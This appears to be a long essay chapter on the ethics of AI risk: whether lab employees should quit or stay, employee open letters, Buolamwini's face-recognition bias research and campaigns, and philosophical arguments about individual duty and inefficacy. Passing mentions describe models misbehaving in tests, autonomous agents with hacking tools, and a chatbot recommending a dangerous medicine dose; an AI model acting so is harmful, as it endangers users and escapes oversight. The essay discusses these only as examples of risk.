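*Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, asked whether it would have been better for everyone if Coxon had worked from within. It suggested that Anthropic needed people like him to raise concerns internally, unless the company was ignoring him completely. This is a fair question, but a pretraining researcher who has been at a company for four months probably can't change its strategy, though the head of a safety team has a better chance. The argument for staying to influence the company is therefore strongest for senior people. They also tend to have contributed the most and to own the most shares, so they should be a little suspicious of how convenient the argument is for them.

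Some people join AI companies because they hope to influence what those companies build. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, left the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, where he said he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. Marks says he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. If the company is going to build the model whatever these people do, it is better that someone conscientious shapes how it behaves.

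In February 2026, Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. According to AFP, the company argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry and make it less safe. A researcher who says "if I quit, they'll hire someone worse" is making the same argument about their own job.

This argument has some merit. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, thought that a slowdown by one company would do little, though he agreed that there are good plans for a global one. But every company can make the same argument. Anthropic and OpenAI can point to each other, and both can point to China, and each can sincerely think that it is the careful one. Coxon told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China, and that it helped to justify pushing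 ahead.

The argument also has no stopping point. It seems to justify building at a 10% or a 50% risk of extinction, as long as a rival would be slightly worse. Someone who relies on it should be able to say in advance what would make them stop. Anthropic once had roughly this kind of rule, and it's a bad sign that it dropped the rule when competition increased. Short pauses seem possible, since OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed under tighter controls.

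### What changes if a successor does 95% of the work?

Suppose that a company is building a dangerous model and that one researcher's work this year will bring the model forward by 10 days. She resigns. If nobody takes over her work, the model comes 10 days later. If the company hires someone who does 95% as much, it comes half a day later. All of these numbers are invented, as are the others in this table:

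| What happens after she resigns | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| Nobody replaces her | 10 days |
| A successor does 95% of her work | 0.5 days |
| Four equally productive colleagues also leave, and all five successors do 95% | 2.5 days |
| The same five leave, but their successors do only 70% | 15 days |
| A successor does 95%, and her warning adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a 100-day halt | 2.5 days |

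The figure in the last row is the half-day from before plus 2% of 100 days. Her influence on other people matters four times as much as the work she withholds, even though she is unlikely to bring about a halt. The fourth row shows what happens when skilled people are scarce. A company can easily replace one researcher, but it may not find five good ones at once.

Staying has effects on other people too. If she has a 3% chance of persuading the company from inside to spend another 100 days on testing, staying is worth an expected three days of delay and she should stay, but if the chance is 2%, she should quit. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a percentage point, so it would be a mistake to tell all employees that the expected results require them to quit, or to stay.

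Delay is also an imperfect measure of safety. If a researcher's resignation slows down a careful company while a reckless one catches up, the delay may do harm. Her replacement may be just as productive but less willing to report that a model misbehaved in a test, which would count against resigning.

Replaceability is also a problem for safety researchers. If a successor would do 95% of a safety researcher's work, staying adds only the other 5%. A person can't consistently say both that quitting is pointless because anybody could do the job and that staying is vital because the job does so much good. To argue that staying is vital, they have to claim that they are unusually good at the job or that their likely successor is unusually careless, which is sometimes true.

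People can be complicit in harmful work even if someone else would have done it in their place. A getaway driver, for example, can't defend himself in court by proving that someone else was available to drive. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. The older colleague who offers him the job argues that if George refuses, it will go to someone without scruples who will push the research along faster. If only results count, George ought to accept. Williams thought this leaves out something important, the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do.

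An employee who concludes that their own work is wrong has a good reason to stop doing it, even if someone else would take it over. Whether they would be replaced matters to a different claim, that they must resign to prevent the harm. They might also avoid the work they object to by moving to another role in the same company, though they would still be helping a company whose main project they reject.

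### Can you believe the risk is over 10% and go on building?

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies to Coxon more shocking than the resignation. As he saw it, employees of an American company were publicly saying that they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. Newport doesn't share their fear, because he doubts that programs built around language models can become superintelligent, but he argues that their conduct is indefensible given their own beliefs.

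Newport thinks the danger comes from one kind of system, programs that act for days without human supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. He says the companies could stop developing them at almost no cost to their projected revenue, because most of what customers want doesn't require them. If he's right, commercial pressure is a poor excuse for building them. But many customers want AI that works alone on long tasks, so he probably underestimates the cost.

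He is unfair to suggest a lack of interest, since Marks had written that many staff "desperately want to slow down". The more serious reply is that Hubinger's 10% is an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, whoever builds it, and not of how much of that risk comes from Anthropic. To use invented numbers again, Anthropic makes people safer if the risk without it would be 12%, because its rivals would take less care, and less safe if the risk without it would be 8%, because the race would be slower. Its defenders need the first case to be true, and they haven't shown that it is.

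The burden of proof belongs with the companies, just as an engineer who wants to open a bridge has to show that it will stand. The people whom AI companies expose to this risk never agreed to it, and a company is a poor judge of whether it is more responsible than its competitors. Newport's criticism is therefore strong against people who make models more capable, but weaker against someone like Marks, whose work might lower the risk whether or not Anthropic should exist.

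### Acting together without leaving

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, on July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Coxon, Hubinger and Leike are all on the list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026) copied that day in *Pacing the Frontier*.

In the statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories write that AI could help create "a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed". They say that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that progress then outruns people's ability to understand or control the results. Society "may need the option to buy time", they argue, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They therefore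 ask the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The copied list has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to figures thezvi quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

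The signatories wanted the option of a pause, but they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories also did not say how a slowdown would work or what should trigger it, and they didn't promise to do anything themselves if the government ignored them.

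The request is modest enough that people who disagree about a great deal could sign it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to the race. Jeff Klingner, also at Google, hoped coordination would become possible once people at all the companies, and in China and the United States, knew the others wanted to slow down too.

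Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction, was glad the statement existed but thought it was "softpedaling". If experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it, and its engineers wouldn't start by praising the better commutes it could bring. thezvi replied that stronger wording would have lost many signatures. Both are probably right, but the milder wording also let company leaders sign without changing anything. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the language, so the statement puts little pressure on the company.

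Employees of Google and OpenAI had made a more confrontational request earlier in 2026, in a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". The US Defense Department wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, and Anthropic had refused. The signers urged the leaders of their own companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing those two uses as well. They recognized that the companies faced a collective action problem, writing that the government was trying to divide them "with fear that the other will give in".

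Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The organizers came from outside the companies and verified that every signer was a current employee. About half of the signers withheld their names, compared with about a quarter of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. This may be because people thought it was riskier to make demands of their own bosses than to sign something their bosses supported.

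A reader who commented on thezvi's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and gave an example from OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within days. The employees had powerful allies and their own shares to protect, so theirs was an easier cause than slowing down AI. But because they acted together, OpenAI could not have replaced them all, and nobody had to resign alone. Researchers who want a slowdown could make a similar pledge to stop work on more capable models once, say, half of their colleagues had signed, and nobody would have to give up a job until then.

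## Why would people who did not build AI have a duty?

Most people have never trained an AI model or worked for a company that does, so they can't owe the public a warning as experts or makers. Joy Buolamwini still appeals to them. She is a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a nonprofit that campaigns against harms from AI. On her website, she writes, "If you have a face you have a place in this conversation," and calls everyday people "essential in the fight for algorithmic justice".

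### The Gender Shades study

Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT when a face recognition program she was working on failed to detect her dark skin. According to Mosley in *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, the program detected her only when she put on a white mask. She called this the "coded gaze", meaning that the people with the power to shape technology build their own preferences and priorities into it. But her experience alone couldn't show how common the problem was.

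Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The existing collections of test photos were poor for this purpose, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments have many women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker, and ran the photos through the programs in April and May 2017. The error rates were:

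| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have truthfully advertised an accuracy of nearly 94%, which sounds good until you learn who got the wrong answers.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The programs' error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%, and none was above 6% for any other group.

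The study tested only programs from 2017 that guess a person's sex. Police and airports want programs that recognize who someone is, which is a different task, and Buolamwini and Gebru said further work would have to show whether the same gaps appear in that task.

### Taxpayers and travelers as witnesses

AJL also treats people harmed by algorithms as witnesses. During its campaign against face scans at the US tax agency, the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock told TNW (2022) that campaigners can win strong federal legislation "when people with lived experience of harm" organize together. People standing in line can report whether officers follow an agency's policy that face scans are voluntary, which a laboratory test can't show.

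The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, planned to make people verify their identity through a private company, ID.me, before using certain online services. According to The Hustle's *The IRS and facial recognition, explained*, a taxpayer submitted a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and ID.me's software compared them. Buolamwini argued against the plan in The Atlantic. In late January 2022, AJL and other groups started a petition, asking taxpayers only to add their names. It called for the IRS to cancel the plan and for an investigation into how the government had come to hire ID.me, according to Fight for the Future (2022), a digital rights group that led the campaign.

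On February 7, the Treasury confirmed that the IRS was dropping the plan. The decision can't be credited to the petition alone, since the Treasury was already considering changes when the petition began and lawmakers from both parties had objected. Two weeks later, the IRS announced live video chat with an agent as a new option. AJL and more than 40 other groups, led by the privacy organization EPIC, also asked other federal and state agencies to drop ID.me (EPIC, 2022). Biometric Update's *ITIF, former DHS exec push back on criticisms of facial recognition* reports disagreement with the campaigners from a technology think tank, which wanted a more measured response from the IRS, and a former homeland security official, who argued that the proposed alternatives would hurt taxpayers.

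The airport campaign has achieved less, although it asked for more. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) photographs travelers at checkpoints and compares each face with the person's identity document. TSA policy allows anyone to decline. In 2023 AJL began a campaign called Freedom Flyers, which told travelers about this right and asked them to report their experience on a "scorecard" and tell other people about it.

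*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analyzed 420 scorecards about flights from March 2024 to early June 2025. Only four respondents said an officer had asked for their consent. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded and 29 failed, while the rest were unclear or didn't know. Another 174 didn't ask, and 83 of them hadn't known they could. One traveler reported that an officer replied, "really? That's ridiculous, you must be stupid". Another said the officer told him that speaking up was the right way to do it.

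These figures probably don't describe ordinary travelers. Anyone could fill in the scorecard on AJL's website, and it probably attracted people who were motivated to complain, as van der Velde (2026) suspects in *TSA's face scan is two programs*. More than half of the respondents had asked to opt out, which would be strange in a normal airport line. The scorecards are still good evidence that some officers ignore the policy, because a few dozen honest reports are enough to show that. They are poor evidence about the technology's accuracy, because a third of the people who may have been scanned couldn't tell whether it had worked, and someone it rejects can't tell from that alone whether it rejects people like them more often. Someone has to run a study like Gender Shades to find that out.

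The government's case on accuracy has improved. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that Homeland Security's tests found an accuracy above 99%, with the lowest rate, 98%, for Black volunteers. Campaigners would have much less to object to if unequal errors were their only complaint. But an accurate system can also be abused, a point made in an episode of the podcast Design Matters with Buolamwini, so people also have to ask which technologies they want at all. Computer scientists have no special authority on that question, which makes it a better reason than error rates for inviting everyone whose face could be scanned to take part.

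Buolamwini and colleagues asked TSA to halt the scans, but it hasn't. The technology was at 16 airports when a group of senators objected in February 2023, and at more than 250 by spring 2025. TSA now says about 350 machines can do the scans. In September 2026, *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) also reported new biometric gates.

The campaigners' allies have had some success with oversight. Homeland Security's inspector general announced an audit in January 2025, after a request from Senator Jeff Merkley. DHS OIG (2025) told him that it considers complaints and reports from outside organizations when choosing what to audit. The public summary came out in September 2026. Van der Velde reported that the auditors found a vendor could extract images of passengers' licenses and passports without TSA's knowledge, and that TSA accepted all three privacy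 recommendations. That month, Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill against federal use of face recognition (IANS, 2026, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*). The bill would require agencies to get explicit permission from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Travelers could still refuse the scan in late November (Miller, 2026, *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*).

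None of this shows that a taxpayer had to sign or that a traveler has to refuse. A place in a conversation sounds like a right, and people don't have to use their rights. At least four moral arguments might support a duty for bystanders as well.

### Preventing serious harm at small cost

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer wrote about refugees from East Bengal who were dying from lack of food, shelter and medical care. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, you should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even though your clothes will get muddy. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether the person in need was a neighbor's child or a stranger thousands of miles away, or whether millions of others could help too. By his argument, people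 can have a duty to prevent harm they did nothing to cause.

The argument is strongest when a small act prevents harm. An AI user who notices that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine can report it in two minutes. A voter whose city is about to buy a faulty program for paying benefits can call a council member. Someone who never uses AI can help a neighbor appeal after the program cuts off her payments. The same principle applies to all three people, and what it requires of them depends only on what they can prevent and how much they would have to give up to do so.

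The burden of acting can be greater than it looks. In AJL's survey, 27 travelers said officers set them aside for extra manual screening after they opted out, and in one case the delay contributed to a missed flight. The benefit can also be hard to identify. Signing a petition about superintelligence doesn't directly rescue anyone, as pulling a child out of a pond does, and Singer's principle requires signing only if it has some chance of preventing harm.

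### Supporting just institutions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a natural duty of justice. It requires us to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us, and to help create just arrangements where there are none yet, at least if we can do so "without too much cost to ourselves". The duty is "natural" because it binds people whatever they have promised or joined. Rawls thought that people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society would want everyone to have this duty, because it would make the institutions that protect them more stable.

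Suppose a country passes a fair law against using untested software to reject job applicants. An employer who uses AI must obey it, even if nobody would catch her breaking it. If there is no such law yet, voters should count a candidate's willingness to pass one in his favor. Someone who never uses AI has as much reason as anyone to support the law, for example by answering a public consultation, because it protects applicants whether or not they use AI.

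Two people could sincerely follow Rawls and still campaign against each other, because people disagree about which institutions are just. One voter may think licenses for training large models would protect the public, while another thinks they would protect the largest companies from competition. Rawls's duty also fits unequal treatment more easily than extinction risk, which threatens everyone alike. But imposing a grave risk on people who never agreed to it can be unjust even if nobody escapes it, so I don't think the argument fails for extinction risk.

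### Taking part in unjust structures

Iris Marion Young's argument grew out of campaigns against sweatshops. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), she asked what people who buy clothes owe to the people who sew them. A shopper takes part, with millions of others, in a process that keeps wages low and factories dangerous, though she hasn't mistreated the workers and isn't to blame for their conditions. Young concluded that all the participants share a responsibility to change the process and can meet it only by acting with others. How much each should do depends on how much power they have to change the process, how much they gain from it now, how much they would gain from a better one, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together.

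Each traveler who accepts a face scan in an airport line makes it slightly harder for the next person to refuse, although none of them has done anything wrong. One traveler in AJL's survey wrote that the norm was "to just quietly accept" the scan, so refusing felt uncomfortable.

Someone who pays for a chatbot gives its maker money and a reason to expand. By Young's standard, she should join other customers in demanding better conduct, and she should do more if she buys AI for a hospital than if she uses it to plan holidays. Voters take part through the public agencies that spend their taxes on AI. People who never use AI may contribute almost nothing, but Young thought that even the victims of an unjust process share responsibility for changing it, since they have the greatest interest in doing so. If the police arrest a man because of a false face match, it is reasonable to say that other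 people need to hear from him to fix the problem well and should make it easy for him to speak, but it would be harsh to say that he owes the public a campaign.

Young wanted this kind of responsibility to supplement blame, not replace it. It suits harms that build up from many ordinary acts. If a few companies knowingly create a danger, blame fits them better, and a customer's share of the responsibility looks minor beside theirs.

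### A citizen's share in the decision

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. Buolamwini's line about having a face is close to this principle, and so is the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, insofar as the call makes public support a condition of building it. But a right to take part doesn't create a duty to do so, just as a right to marry doesn't create a duty to marry.

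One way to argue for a duty is to add that officials act in citizens' name, with power and money that come from citizens. The owners of an apartment building who hire a manager can't ignore him for years and then say they aren't responsible for how he treats the tenants. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argued that citizens still have no duty to vote, because they can serve the common good in other ways, and that people who would vote badly shouldn't vote. I find this persuasive about voting itself, but by his own argument those who do vote must do it well.

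So a voter should learn enough about AI to compare what the candidates would do about it. AI users have the same share as other citizens, because the share comes from citizenship. Not using AI is therefore a bad excuse here, although it was a fairly good one against Young's argument. Many people can't vote in the countries where the frontier AI companies are based. They may have a claim to a say, but that gives them grounds for complaint more than a duty to act.

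### Is there any limit to what people owe?

Because there is always another drowning child to save, Singer's principle would require you to keep rescuing them until the next rescue meant sacrificing something as important as a child's life. Singer accepted this. He also offered a weaker version, which lets you stop once you would have to sacrifice anything morally significant, but he preferred the stronger one. Extinction risk makes the principle even more demanding, because almost any sacrifice seems trivial compared with the deaths of everyone.

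One might reply that people owe only their fair share. Singer considered the argument that he need give only £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. He answered that the others weren't giving, and everybody knew it. Liam Murphy defended the fair-share view in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), arguing that we needn't make up for people who do nothing. But this implies that if two adults see two children drowning in the pond and one adult walks away, the other may save one child and go home, which is surely wrong.

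But most appeals about AI differ from the pond case. No one is the only person who can save a particular victim, and many people can share the burden of governing a technology over many years, so it makes sense to limit what each person must give up. Rawls stated such a limit, and Young's standard adjusts what people owe according to their position. The limit can rise in an emergency, as it does when governments conscript people for a war, but then a government should set the burden by law so that it doesn't fall only on the people who worry most. The objection therefore defeats appeals for ordinary people to give up everything else, but not a request for an evening's work.

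### Shouldn't companies and governments fix it?

The airport campaign shows how a burden can shift to individuals. Because the camera is on by default, a traveler who objects has to know about the right to refuse, speak before the scan and perhaps put up with an irritated officer while other people wait. In AJL's survey, 82 respondents said they had been scanned before they had a chance to opt out. TSA can point to its *Facial Recognition Technology* page, which tells travelers they may decline, but that notice doesn't show that everyone who didn't decline had agreed.

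Buolamwini and colleagues take much the same view. They write that opting out "does not work", given officers' power over travelers, and want any program that Congress approves to scan only people who ask for it. They see refusing the scan as a stopgap and a way to gather evidence. The objection is therefore good against an appeal that stops at private conduct, such as "choose an ethical chatbot". Hinton makes the same point in his remark about separating plastic bags. The objection is much weaker against an appeal to press the agency or the company to change, because that puts the burden back on the institution that should bear it.

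Giving one person a duty also doesn't reduce anyone else's. A landlord has to repair a broken smoke alarm. His tenants should tell him about it and call the fire department if he ignores them, but their call doesn't make him any less responsible.

In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) combines both ideas. Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies, thinks losing control of AI is too large a risk to leave to the goodwill of individual actors, and proposes an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. The essay also describes neglect of the risk as "a moral choice we are making collectively, by inaction". The two ideas are consistent if individuals' duty is to support such institutions. Even then, a nurse who works nights should not be blamed as much for inaction as a minister who could propose the panel.

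### Why AI and not malaria?

A person who spends every free evening raising money for malaria nets might fairly ask why they should give any of that time to AI. Chatonsky answers a similar question about climate change by arguing for action on both, because climate change is the better-known danger and AI is more uncertain but has a worse possible outcome. A government with thousands of officials can act on both, but a person with two free evenings a week can't do much of that and has to choose.

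Chatonsky argues more convincingly that the world has spent forty years building institutions for climate change and has very few for AI. When few people work on a problem, one more person may achieve more. But that person needs something useful to do, and a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to help. Under Singer's principle, people should go wherever they can prevent the most harm, which might be AI for a lawyer who understands the technology and malaria for almost anyone with money to give. The other three arguments don't rank AI first either, because people live under many unjust institutions, buy phones and clothes as well as chatbots, and vote on more than one issue. Within AI, present harms and extinction risk also compete for people's effort.

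The objection defeats the claim that everybody must work on AI, so the malaria volunteer isn't failing in a duty. But she can still be expected to do things that barely interfere with her other work, like reporting the dangerous medical advice or considering AI when she is voting anyway.

### Which of these duties are perfect?

Young's argument supports at most an imperfect duty, because she leaves people to judge how to do their share and with whom. A citizen's share in public decisions does too, unless the law requires a particular act, as it does in countries where voting is compulsory. Rawls's duty to help create just arrangements is imperfect, but the duty to comply with an existing just law is perfect.

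Singer's principle requires someone to take a particular action only when it would prevent a particular serious harm with little sacrifice and no other action would do so equally well. Such cases are rare in campaigns about AI. Someone who has just seen a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose may have to report it that day. People who have just heard a talk about extinction have much more freedom in how they respond, so a speaker who tells them all that they must march on Saturday needs a further argument.

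## Can one person's action make a difference?

Someone told that she must march on Saturday can reply that the march will achieve just as much without her. The same reply applies to most of what the public is asked to do about AI. A legislator who gets 10,001 emails will almost certainly vote as he would have after 10,000. One ballot hardly ever decides a national election, and a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users won't change its plans because one of them leaves.

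Each of these acts also requires some sacrifice, if only of an evening. The philosopher Mark Budolfson defends the familiar idea that nobody is required to do something they know to be "both costly and futile". If one more email is futile, the person has no duty to send it. Nor do any of the other 10,000 people have a duty to write, even if they all agree that the harm is terrible and that the campaign would succeed if they all wrote. The objection is therefore hard to dismiss as an excuse for not caring.

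### The Sunday drive

The best-known version of the objection is about climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. He went through the moral principles that might forbid it and concluded that none does. Climate change will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and nobody can trace a storm or a heat wave to it. He compared the exhaust to a quart of water poured into a flooding river.

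Sinnott-Armstrong argued that if a bridge is unsafe, the government ought to fix it and people have to press it to do so. They don't have to fill in a crack themselves, even if the bridge would be safe once everybody had filled one in. He thought it better to enjoy the Sunday drive while working to make it illegal than to stay at home and do nothing to change the law. By the same reasoning, people have to press for laws on AI but don't have to cancel their chatbot subscriptions.

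A philosophy teacher, in notes on *It's Not My Fault*, worries that this argument goes too far. If one drive does no harm because the flood would come anyway, then by the same reasoning one letter to a politician does no good because the vote would go the same way without it. Sinnott-Armstrong needs to explain how a small political act can matter, but the most popular explanation also casts doubt on his conclusion about driving.

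### A small chance of tipping a large outcome

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances of affecting very many people. A voter is extremely unlikely to decide a national election, but if the better candidate would benefit a whole country, that small chance may be reason enough to vote.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers a shopper who wonders whether to buy a chicken from a factory farm. The butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens only after he has sold about 25. Most purchases therefore change nothing, but a shopper who doesn't know how many he has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more. On average she causes one more chicken to suffer, just as she would if the butcher ordered a new chicken after each sale. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a 1 in T chance of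 affecting T chickens averages one chicken for any T.

Kagan accepts that the answer changes if the shopper has special information. Suppose she somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. The butcher will order two crates whether the total is 66 or 67, so her purchase has no effect on the chickens, apart from any example it sets.

If a legislator would vote no after zero emails and yes after 10,000, there must be a tipping point in between where his vote changes. One might doubt this, because perhaps each email nudges him too slightly to matter and only all of them together have an effect. Kagan replies to a similar doubt with a torture machine that has a thousand switches, each of which raises the current by less than the victim can feel. The victim says he isn't in pain when no switches are on, and says he is when all of them are. If no switch ever changed his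 answer, he would still say at the end that he wasn't in pain, so at least one switch must make a difference he can report.

### What is one email worth?

The argument from small chances comes down to a formula:

*expected benefit of one act = (change in the probability of success due to the act) × (harm prevented if the campaign succeeds)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 emails raise a bill's chance of passing by 1 percentage point. Each email then raises it by one in a million on average. If passed, the bill would cut the chance of a harm to 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points, which would spare 100,000 of them on average. Each email therefore spares an average of 0.1 people (one-millionth of 100,000), so an afternoon spent writing ten emails would spare one person on average.

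The average comes from about one chance in a billion that a given email saves all 100 million people. Otherwise, the email saves nobody. If all 10,000 senders ignore a chance that small, as some people will feel they can, they give up saving 1,000 people on average.

Legislators may not respond to every email equally, though. Suppose they ignore a campaign until it reaches 10,000 emails, then the bill's chance rises by the whole percentage point, and further emails add nothing. Your email now matters only if exactly 9,999 other people write, but in that case it is worth 1,000 people. The campaign might also annoy legislators. In the last two rows of the table, the 10,000 emails cause a backlash that lowers the bill's chance by 2 percentage points instead of raising it by 1.

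| Situation | People spared per email, on average |
|---|---|
| Every email counts equally | 0.1 |
| Threshold; any number of other emails from 0 to 19,999 is equally likely | 0.05 |
| Threshold; any number from 9,000 to 10,999 is equally likely | 0.5 |
| Threshold; you know that at most 5,000 others will write | 0 |
| No threshold; 20% chance of a backlash | 0.04 |
| No threshold; 40% chance of a backlash | −0.02 |

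A threshold can make an email worth more or less than before, depending on how close the campaign is likely to get to it. If you know the campaign will fall far short, writing is pointless, but recruiting 5,000 more people would not be. If the emails could cause a backlash, they do harm on average once the chance of one is above one in three, and then a person who cares about the bill has a reason not to write.

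The formula's result is only as accurate as its inputs, and nobody can directly measure a one-in-a-million effect. The average effect may also be a poor guide to the effect of one more email. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues against Kagan's reply, partly on the grounds that real supply chains have a lot of slack. If stores routinely throw away unsold meat, one shopper's choice can change how much is wasted without affecting the farm, so her chance of changing an order may be far smaller than the simple calculation implies. A campaign faces the same problem when a legislator has already promised his vote to party leaders.

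If each email does only a hundredth of the good first estimated, an hour of writing at ten minutes per email would spare 0.006 people on average, not 0.6, and an hour at a food bank may well do more good. Nye (2024) argues that the effort people owe to a shared cause should depend on its expected benefit, which favors strategic political action over gestures. So the formula shows that one act can be worth doing, but not that any particular email is worth sending, let alone that sending it is a duty. That also depends on how likely the harm is, which researchers dispute.

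### Helping without being decisive

The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks the debate has put too much weight on whether one act changes the outcome. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she uses a case of Parfit's in which ten thousand men in a desert are painfully thirsty. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, and the driver will share out the water equally among the men. One pint gives each man about one more drop, which seems too little for him to feel, so it is unclear why anyone should give up her pint.

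Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, answers that an act can help even if it makes no difference to the result, though she thinks some contributions are superfluous. When people each add a pint of water to a cart for thirsty men, your pint helps, roughly, as long as the men might still stay thirsty partly because too few people gave. Once the cart is sure to carry plenty, another pint is useless. By this standard, an email to a campaign for a bill helps while the campaign may still fail for lack of support, but not after the bill has passed.

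Other philosophers have looked for a reason to give water that doesn't depend on results, such as expressing solidarity with the thirsty men. Nefsky objects that you could express solidarity just as well by holding up a banner and keeping your water. Her objection also applies to political action. If the only reason to march against an AI company is to show that you care, you could wear a badge instead, so an organizer has to explain how marching might help.

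Fanciullo disputes Nefsky's account in *What Is the Point of Helping?* If the men would have felt exactly the same without your pint, it is hard to say what your help achieved. Nefsky could reply that you didn't know this when you poured it. But then the chance of making a difference seems to be what gives you a reason to pour, and her answer looks more like Kagan's than she wants. Nefsky's account still describes well how people in campaigns think. They see themselves as helping to bring about a result, and few would say that a 30-vote margin for the bill meant they had wasted their time.

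The two accounts usually lead to the same advice. Under both, people should join a campaign that may succeed but hasn't yet, and neither gives them a reason to join one they know is hopeless. Anyone who thinks efforts to stop the race toward superintelligence are hopeless therefore gets no reason from either account to join them.

### Krueger's case that AI is a political choice

David Krueger, an assistant professor of AI at the University of Montreal, has built an organization on the claim that people can stop AI. He says he initiated the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. He then joined the founding team of the British government's AI Safety Institute. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he soon quit because he couldn't speak to the public and thought the institute's work was inadequate to the risk. He later founded Evitable, as in "not inevitable". According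 to the nonprofit's fundraising page, Evitable wants to "inform and organize the public", and its core message is that AI is "a political choice".

Krueger told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, that he welcomed the industry's own calls to slow down but thought they didn't go far enough or fast enough. He said he wanted "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development".

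His argument is about hardware. An AI model is software, and once people have copies, getting them all back is extremely hard. But companies need huge numbers of specialized chips to train a more powerful model, and they keep those chips in large data centers. Few companies can make such chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Governments could therefore stop production, shut the factories and remove chips already in use. Krueger told Mattila that ordinary computers and phones could stay.

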